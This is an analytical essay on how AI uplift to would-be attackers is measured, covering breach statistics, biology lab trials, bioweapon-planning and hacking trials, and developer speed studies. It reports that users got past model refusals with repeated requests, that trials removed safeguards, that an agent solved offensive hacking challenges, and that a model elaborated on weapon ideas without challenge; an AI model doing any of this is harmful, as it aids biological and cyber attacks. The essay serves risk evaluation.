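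Percentages attributed to AI sometimes measure something else. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* claimed in its headline that AI helped hackers in all of those breaches, and ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) repeated the mistake.

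### Involvement and share of the work

Even a reliable percentage of attacks involving AI would not be the percentage of the work that AI did. If all attacks require the same amount of work, the two are related as follows:

AI's share of all work = share of attacks with AI × AI's average share of the work in those attacks

With AI used in 84 percent of attacks, it would do 0.84 percent of all the work if it only wrote phishing emails, and these took one of every hundred hours spent on each attack, but 67 percent if it did 80 percent of the work in each.

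The evidence for ransomware is closer to the low end. The security company Proofpoint (2026) surveyed 953 cybersecurity professionals in 12 countries, and 65 percent of the organisations affected by ransomware said that AI had made the attack more effective. They had in mind more convincing phishing, impersonation and credential theft, which mostly happen at the start of an attack. Proofpoint's strategy chief, Ryan Kalember, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware", according to Greenberg. The 65 percent figure also relies on a comparison that respondents had to imagine, because they never saw the same attack without AI.

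Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026) describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a human operator and partly by an AI agent. It was the first such case that the security firm Bitdefender had investigated. If agents were already doing much of the work in most ransomware attacks, Bitdefender would probably have investigated one earlier.

### Attackers missing from the data

Surveys of ransomware victims leave out failed attacks, so they can't show whether AI makes success more likely. Let a be the share of all attempts, successful or not, that involve AI. If AI is involved in 84 percent of the successful ones, the relative risk is:

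RR = (0.84 / 0.16) × (1 − a) / a

If attackers use AI in half of their attempts, RR is 5.25. If they use it in 84 percent, RR is 1 and AI makes no difference. If they use it in 95 percent, RR is about 0.28, and attempts with AI succeed far less often than those without. The same survey result is compatible with all three. Nobody has a good estimate of a, because most failed attempts go unreported.

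Anthropic's sample has different gaps. It leaves out attackers the company did not catch and those who used a competitor's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without a provider keeping logs. Careful professionals may well prefer open-weight models, in which case the sample understates how much skilled groups use AI. Attackers used Claude Code in 80 percent of the accounts, but the sample could overstate the use of agents, because people who want an agent may be especially likely to choose Claude. If Claude refuses requests for help inside a victim's network, attackers may take them to another model, and the 6.5 percent figure for lateral movement would partly reflect Anthropic's safeguards.

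Incident responders could fill some of these gaps, because victims call them regardless of which model the attacker used, but their published figures don't yet do so. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, yet its analysis of the techniques for which attackers use AI relies on Anthropic's accounts. Microsoft's annual report describes AI as speeding up attacks and making advanced techniques easier, according to *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026). No responder appears to have published the share of its cases in which it found evidence of AI. The best evidence for such a count would come from attackers' own servers, provided that investigators also reported the servers on which they found no trace of AI.

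## Trials in the biology laboratory

Unlike ban records and breach surveys, a randomized trial includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. The success rates of its two groups therefore directly estimate p1 and p0, the chances of success with and without AI, for the kind of person and task studied.

Active Site, a US research nonprofit, ran the largest published trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the full results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

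### Active Site's trial

The team tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. It recruited 153 adults around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81 percent were undergraduates. The team paid participants an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing.

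Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask another person for help. The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The team chose low-risk materials, including a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

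Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names, and the team mixed samples from both groups before assessing them. The team had registered its main outcome in advance, which was completing all three "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Registration stops researchers from choosing whichever outcome looks best afterwards. The team later lowered the virus yield that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure and switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before learning who was in which group, so it could not have used them to favour one side.

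Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
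| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

### "No significant effect" and "probably a modest effect"

For the main outcome, P was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well in about three out of four such trials. The result is therefore not evidence that AI helped, but nor does it show that AI didn't help. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

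The results for individual tasks look somewhat better for AI. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where P was 0.059, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, P was 0.025, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The team also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which raises the chance that one looks significant by luck.

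Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which gives a probability for each possible size of effect. The analysis treats the effects on different tasks as related, so results from the 95 people who grew cells also inform the estimates for tasks that few completed. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimated multiplier was 1.32, even though slightly fewer people in the AI group had completed them.

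These results are consistent. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if AI had no effect, and an 85.5 percent probability of some benefit still leaves 14.5 percent for no benefit or harm. An increase of 1.4 times is also well inside the interval for the main outcome. But the Bayesian estimate depends more on assumptions. The team did this analysis after seeing the results, and most of its information comes from the easier tasks. If a chatbot is good at explaining how to look after cells but bad at choosing DNA, success at the first task is weak evidence of success at the second.

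### Statistical power when almost nobody succeeds

A trial's power is its chance of producing a significant result when there really is an effect of a given size. For 90 percent power in a one-sided test like Active Site's, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 8.6 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

The team expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With those rates, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 the team planned for. But only 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded. If AI doubled the odds of success from that level, raising the success rate to 12.3 percent, a trial would need about 440 people per group to detect the effect reliably. Detecting an increase of 1.4 times would take about 1,800. Hong and colleagues later calculated that their trial had only about a 36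 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

When success is rare in both groups, the comparison depends on a handful of people. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded and one fewer in the internet group, the AI group's success rate would have been 6.5 percent, higher than the internet group's 5.3 percent.

The main outcome was rare because it required success at three tasks. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, the separate rates would imply that 1.2 percent of the internet group and 2.0 percent of the AI group completed all three. The actual rates were higher because people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others. Of the nine people in the internet group who produced the virus, five also completed the other two core tasks, compared with four of 14 in the AI group. With numbers this small, the difference between the groups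 could easily be due to chance.

The low success rates surprised the experts too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result. The median forecasts were 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. Virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were closest, with 8 and 16 percent.

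The median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the trial's interval for the difference reaches only 6.9 points. They also imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which the trial's interval for the ratio does not exclude. So the forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but they could still be right about the ratio.

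### Partial progress and time

Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI group completed each of the 22 steps except the last step of the DNA task. But the 22 results are not independent, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually completed the first four. A small early lead can therefore show up again at every later step. A model that allows for this by using only the furthest step each person reached gave probabilities of 81 to 96 percent that AI helped, depending on the task.

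A chatbot can help a lot with the early steps, which include choosing an approach and requesting materials. An analyst who counts partial progress will therefore see a larger benefit than one who counts finished work. Which count matters more depends on whether people who got further go on to finish after the eight weeks or are stuck at a step where AI is no help.

The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02). This average counts people who never succeeded as taking the whole study period, so a group with more successes gets a lower average even if its successful members were no faster. Hardly anyone finished all three core tasks, so the averages for those tasks together could hardly differ. They were 52.0 days with AI and 51.9 without, out of a possible 53.

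### What participants did with the advice

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

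Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a real connection. Scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success better. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly double the odds, about the same as the difference between the groups with and without AI on that task. Problem-solving skill may therefore have mattered about as much as access to AI.

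The first interpretation of the trial was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by re-examining the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggests that most failed at the lab work itself. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Excluding them, and four others who used an unsuitable method, left 29 people who could have succeeded. The success rate among those 29 was 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent that the original count implied.

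If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, the AI group's success rate would have been about 32 percent instead of 16. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, wrong advice was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

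### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had made the case for watching people closely. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three in the internet group and four in the AI group. A final test confirmed the protein for two people in the internet group and three in the AI group.

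If AI made no difference, chance would put the AI group at least this far ahead in the final test about half the time. The researchers also helped anyone who was stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and made any effect of AI harder to see.

The researchers learned more by watching the volunteers work. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none, and some found its interruptions distracting. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix the mistakes about equipment, but its long answers slowed people down. A table of passes and failures would omit these details, which a developer could use to judge where a safeguard might stop a malicious user without hindering others.

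The researchers conclude that formal significance tests do not make sense for uplift studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and dividing the work into segments so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if an attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should have at least 100 people, to detect successes that happen about 1 percent of the time. Even with 100 people, there is a 37 percent chance of seeing no such success, and reducing that to 5 percent would take about 300 people.

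Their objection to significance tests goes too far. Without a comparison group, observers who see a chatbot give good advice can't tell whether the person would have found the same advice on YouTube. But the later work on Active Site's transcripts supports their main point. The trial's counts showed that few people succeeded at the DNA task, and researchers needed the notebooks to find out why.

### A 2025 result in December 2026

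METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from running the trial. One of its staff was among the trial's senior authors. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and it cost $1.9 million. METR considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a study, since some biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cost as much. Time is harder to deal with, because four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were added to the trial partway through.

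METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. This would help, but results would still lag behind new models. Active Site's paper appeared nearly eight months after its trial's first session. If each trial took that long and a new one started every six months, the latest published result would concern models that were current 8 to 14 months earlier. METR accepts such a delay only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, because people have already downloaded it.

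No published laboratory trial appears to have used 2026 models or experienced participants, who may more closely resemble the people most able to cause harm. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. In September, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relied on Active Site's trial for evidence on laboratory work. It contrasted the trial's result with the computer-based tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it.

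More recent evidence addresses different questions. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that working scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report covers experienced people, but nobody assigned them to work with or without AI. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests how well agents interpret data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked through a simulated laboratory procedure by itself. These two tests measure what AI can do alone, not whether a novice would succeed more often in the laboratory with AI's help.

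Active Site's result therefore can't be used as an upper limit on what current models contribute, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst case. It is more useful as evidence of how far to trust benchmarks. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet novices with access to o3 and similar models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them. A high score for a 2026 model could also overstate how much the model helps novices, though perhaps by less if it gives better advice.

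The success rate without AI should stay accurate longer than the trial's other results, because it does not depend on any AI model. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work with the internet alone, and 6.6 percent is now the best available estimate. A new trial would still need its own control group, since its participants might be more or less able than Active Site's.

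A repeat trial would also need to be larger. After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. In a trial of the same size with the same result for the internet group, the AI group would have to reach about 17 percent for the difference to be significant.

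## Trials with written plans, test questions and hacking tasks

A trial doesn't need a laboratory if participants only answer questions, write a plan or break into a test network. In biology, AI has helped people far more in such trials than in Active Site's laboratory trial. How much these results reveal about real attacks depends on what the researchers scored and which groups they compared.

### Novices with AI, experts, and models on their own

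Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for the longest exercise. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program and usually did one long task each, randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Those working with AI could use several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

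The team's main result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The two ratios differ more when accuracy starts higher. The same odds ratio would raise accuracy from 50 percent to 81 percent, which is only 1.6 times as high.

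Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight task sets. On virology troubleshooting they scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, and on questions about handling human pathogens they scored 41 percent with AI and 10 percent without it. The exception was the 13-hour virology exercise, where those with AI scored 53 percent and those without it scored 58 percent. The researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the method, and they suspect that this left little for the AI to find. If so, much of the AI's value on such a task lies in locating the right source, and giving everyone that source removes the advantage.

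With AI, the novices also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores. They scored 28 percent to the experts' 22 on virology troubleshooting, for example, but 25 percent to the experts' 33 on molecular biology. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the comparison doesn't show that novices with AI would beat experts given the same time, let alone experts who also had AI.

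The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On molecular biology, the models alone scored 49 percent, about twice what novices using them scored. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the models alone scored 61 percent and novices using them scored 42 percent. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent.

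So the measured uplift is what these particular novices got out of the models, and some of them would have done better by copying the answers unread. Uplift could rise without any new model if users learned when to defer. In this study, participants who deferred more tended to score better, and 83 percent of those with AI tried to verify what it told them. But blind copying is a good strategy only when the model is usually right. About half the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers, and an attacker has no answer key to settle such a disagreement.

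This is why Vaccaro and colleagues ask for three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and both together. Without the AI-alone condition, nobody can tell whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. On the molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored only about half as much as the model alone, giving a synergy ratio of about 0.5. If the ratio were that low for a dangerous task, the user's skill level would offer little protection, because anyone with access to the model could obtain at least what it produces alone.

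### What a better plan is worth

Two early trials asked people to plan biological attacks, and neither found that access to a language model had a significant effect. RAND's 2024 trial compared 15 small teams, some with a language model and the web, others with only the web. OpenAI's trial that year had 50 experts and 50 students. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates such studies, summarises OpenAI's result as mild uplift at most.

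Anthropic has since reported larger effects in its system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the trial in Anthropic's 2025 card gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4.

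These are ratios of scores, so they do not mean that people with Opus 4 were 2.53 times as likely to obtain a weapon. A rubric awards points for each good step, so a plan can earn most of the points and still fail because of one mistake.

In a later trial, described in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 working hours. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", each covering an error that would by itself make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the maximum score, and the six with only the internet averaged 37%, a ratio of 1.73.

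Despite the higher scores, nobody produced a complete protocol. Even the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, so the success rate for written protocols was zero.

One can estimate how far the groups were from success by assuming that errors at the 18 gates are independent and equally likely. With an average of m critical failures, the chance of having none is then:

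P(no critical failure) = (1 − m/18)^18

| Group | Size | Mean critical failures | Implied chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 | 0.12% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, alone | 5 runs | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result | – | 1.8 | 15% |

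Reducing failures from 6.6 to 4.3, a drop of only about a third, would multiply the chance of a flawless protocol by about 27. So a ratio of scores can understate or overstate a change in the chance of success. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful because the remaining errors may be concentrated in a few steps that nearly everyone gets wrong. In that case, the true chance could stay at zero until a model gets those steps right. Anthropic also points out that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to carry out.

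The ratio also depends on the control group. The earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a ratio of 1.97, higher than Mythos Preview's, although participants using Opus 4.5 made more critical errors. That trial had its own control group, and a weak control group raises any model's ratio.

In the agent runs, Mythos Preview worked alone, a condition most trials leave out. It did about as well as biologists working with it, so even people with doctoral training added little on average to this written task.

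In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to construct a scenario for a catastrophic biological agent, and outside experts graded how much the model had helped. No plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. All ten participants had the model, so "uplift" here depends on the graders' opinion of what someone would have managed without it. The graders also noticed that the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without challenging them.

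The UK's AI Security Institute has measured a more useful outcome, whether a protocol is feasible. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely as internet users to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, and that the institute tested this in a real laboratory. This is a ratio of probabilities, so it is closer to counterfactual uplift than a ratio of scores. It would be more informative if the two probabilities were also given.

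### Hacking tasks

Controlled trials of AI help for hackers are scarce. RAND ran the main published one for the UK institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people three "attack chains", each a series of challenges leading from the first step of an attack to the last. Only half the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains with or without AI, so those chains tell us almost nothing about its effect. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The completion results were mostly not statistically significant, but the trial was small for detecting differences of this size. If 10 percent of novices finish without AI and 28 percent finish with it, a one-sided test needs about 77 novices in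 each group to detect the difference 90 percent of the time. RAND had about 78 people in each group across all skill levels.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. That matters for real attacks because many would-be attackers probably give up early. If the explanation is right, a trial that pays participants to stay for the whole session misses part of the effect.

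Some of the same researchers soon gave the challenges to an agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only when a process stalled.

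Together, the two studies imply a very large counterfactual uplift on the harder chains. Almost no one completed them without AI, and by April 2026 someone who could install Claude Code could apparently have them solved. Three things limit this conclusion:

- No novices took part in the second study, so whether they would manage the installation and the prompts is an inference.
- The newer tests changed both the model and the scaffolding. The first trial used chatbots, so some of the gain may come from letting the AI run commands itself.
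- One model took advantage of progress that a different model had left behind on the target system, which means that the runs were not all independent.

The test systems also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future evaluations need people who can detect and respond to an attack, although this makes a test much more expensive and its result dependent on the defenders' skill.

Hacking competitions provide more data but weaker comparisons. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a three-day contest with 36 challenges, where 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a good deal from the agents and less skilled teams did worse with them, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. But the contest was not randomized, so weaker teams may have turned to agents because they were struggling. *Understanding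 Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of 41 participants who worked with AI, reports that skilled users wrote prompts with more technical detail and that novices' vague prompts led to errors, which could also explain the difference. An agent that needs only a simple prompt would remove much of the novices' disadvantage.

Developers mostly test hacking ability without human participants. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, for example, compares models on skills such as exploit development. This AI-alone condition is becoming the more relevant one for hacking, because an agent can carry out an attack as well as describe it.

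### Choices that change the result

Two trials of the same model can disagree because one used a version that refuses dangerous requests. In 2024, RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused, while OpenAI gave its participants a research version with fewer restrictions. In the later hacking trial, the AI refused requests from half of the people using it, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. Anthropic's biology trials remove the safeguards, so they estimate what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. A trial with safeguards estimates the effect of the product as sold. Both are reasonable to measure, but trials without safeguards are the better guide to the model's own capability.

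Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hindered their participants, because 89.6 percent of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. That figure comes from an automated reading of what participants wrote, and not mentioning difficulty is weak evidence of having had none. The same method recorded language model refusals for 22 percent of the control group, who were not supposed to be using a language model.

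Control groups are now hard to keep free of AI. Search engines place AI-written answers above their results, so Zhang's team told people in the control condition to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves these out. The team also logged all use of the models on its own platform, but could not rule out that someone opened a chatbot elsewhere. If a share c of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group, the measured difference shrinks:

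measured difference = (1 − c) × (p1 − p0)

Suppose the true success rates are 30 percent with AI and 10 percent without, and a quarter of the control group cheats by using AI. The control group then succeeds 15 percent of the time. The difference between the groups falls from 20 percentage points to 15, and the AI group succeeds twice as often as the control group instead of three times as often.

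The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites and keeping the two groups apart. They also suggest offering an amnesty afterwards, so that participants can admit to cheating and researchers can exclude their data. There is also a case for letting the control group see the AI answers in search results, because an attacker in 2026 will see them on any search page and hardly anyone now searches without them.

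*Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next. It cites a METR survey in which 30 to 50 percent of software developers said they had held back some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI. Such a comparison is easier to run, but it measures only the effect of the newest generation. If each of five generations raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.2, no single trial would look alarming, but the chance would end up 2.5 times as high. One of the practitioners calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Keeping one old baseline, even an unrealistic one, would show the total increase.

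Trial results also depend on participants' skill with AI. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner may show little uplift now but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use the tools. Another complained that people confuse how well users perform with a model today with how well they will perform after having it for a few years. A developer deciding on a release needs to know about later performance, which a trial doesn't measure. The AI's score when working alone can serve as a rough guide to what more practised users might reach.

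Payment can affect effort and honesty. Zhang's team paid most of the people who answered written questions by the hour, with no bonus for right answers, and argued that this gave participants little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question. A determined attacker would have more reason to persist, though it isn't clear whether extra persistence would help people more with AI or without it.

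Finally, graders may respond to style. In Zhang's study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear. Style could hardly affect multiple-choice scores, but someone grading a long plan may reward fluent detail, or recognise the AI's style and so learn which group the writer was in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency and length without improving the ability researchers want to measure. Counting critical errors, as Anthropic did, should reduce this risk.

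### How much evidence to ask for, and what to publish

Methodologists disagree about which mistake a trial should guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues consider it worse to miss a dangerous effect than to raise a false alarm. They keep the usual significance threshold of 0.05 but want a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which makes false alarms rarer.

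| Success rate without and with AI | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 76 | 116 |
| 1% and 5% | 466 | 711 |

These figures assume a two-sided test and a 95 percent chance of detecting the effect. The stricter threshold requires about 50 percent more people, but the groups in Anthropic's trials, with 6 to 12 people each, are far too small by either standard. Groups of that size can show a significant difference in average scores, because a score gives more information per person than a success or failure does, but they cannot establish that a rare success is still rare. For a safety decision, the approach of Vaccaro and colleagues seems better, particularly their advice that researchers with a null result test whether the effect is small enough to fall within limits set in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference".

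Readers can judge these trials only if developers publish the details. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the researchers expected three of them never to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One practitioner said that model cards often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise.

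McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist for such reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It covers which result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which model version the testers used and with what safeguards, who the graders were and how far they agreed, and how uncertain the result is. They wrote it for benchmarks and added only preliminary guidance on human trials, but most of the items apply to both. Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview protocol trial meets the checklist fairly well. It gives the group sizes, the working time, the state of the safeguards and the score that would have counted as notable. It omits who the graders were, how far they agreed, and whether participants were randomly assigned to models.

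When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that an independent body see the full evidence and publish a statement about it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no sign of such a check for the biological and chemical evidence in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. But they noted that this judgement relied heavily on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. They also noted that Anthropic had given outside testers a similar version of the model to examine other risks.

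## Measuring the time that AI saves

Researchers who run misuse trials mostly measure whether people succeed, so their results contain little about time saved. Most of the evidence on time comes from ordinary software development, where people leave dated records of their work and employers want to know whether AI is worth its cost. Hacking resembles this work in some ways, since both involve writing and debugging code, but software developers don't work against an opponent.

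### METR's developer trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers, who were paid $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

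METR believes that the slowdown has ended and that developers in 2026 work faster with AI. But if skilled developers could be wrong about whether AI saved them any time at all, a suspect's statement that a job would have taken a month without AI is weak evidence. Surveys have the same problem. According to Kwa (2026), METR's respondents put their own gain at about 2 times in 2026, while the median at Anthropic was 4 times. METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

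METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably put off others. Many who took part held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI.

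One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has two such tasks, and eight others that take 2 hours either way. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed-up of 2.8 times. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial will show no speed-up. A participant in the first trial described similar choices in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so task selection may also partly explain the 19 percent slowdown.

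Other problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long each task had taken. If researchers set the tasks, as RAND did in its hacking trial, participants can't select them, but researchers still can't make people who depend on AI volunteer to work without it.

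### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Amy Deng of METR (2026) tried a cheaper method that needs no control group. She used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026, and proceeded in four steps:

1. A language model summarised what the agent did in each session and kept the code changes in full.
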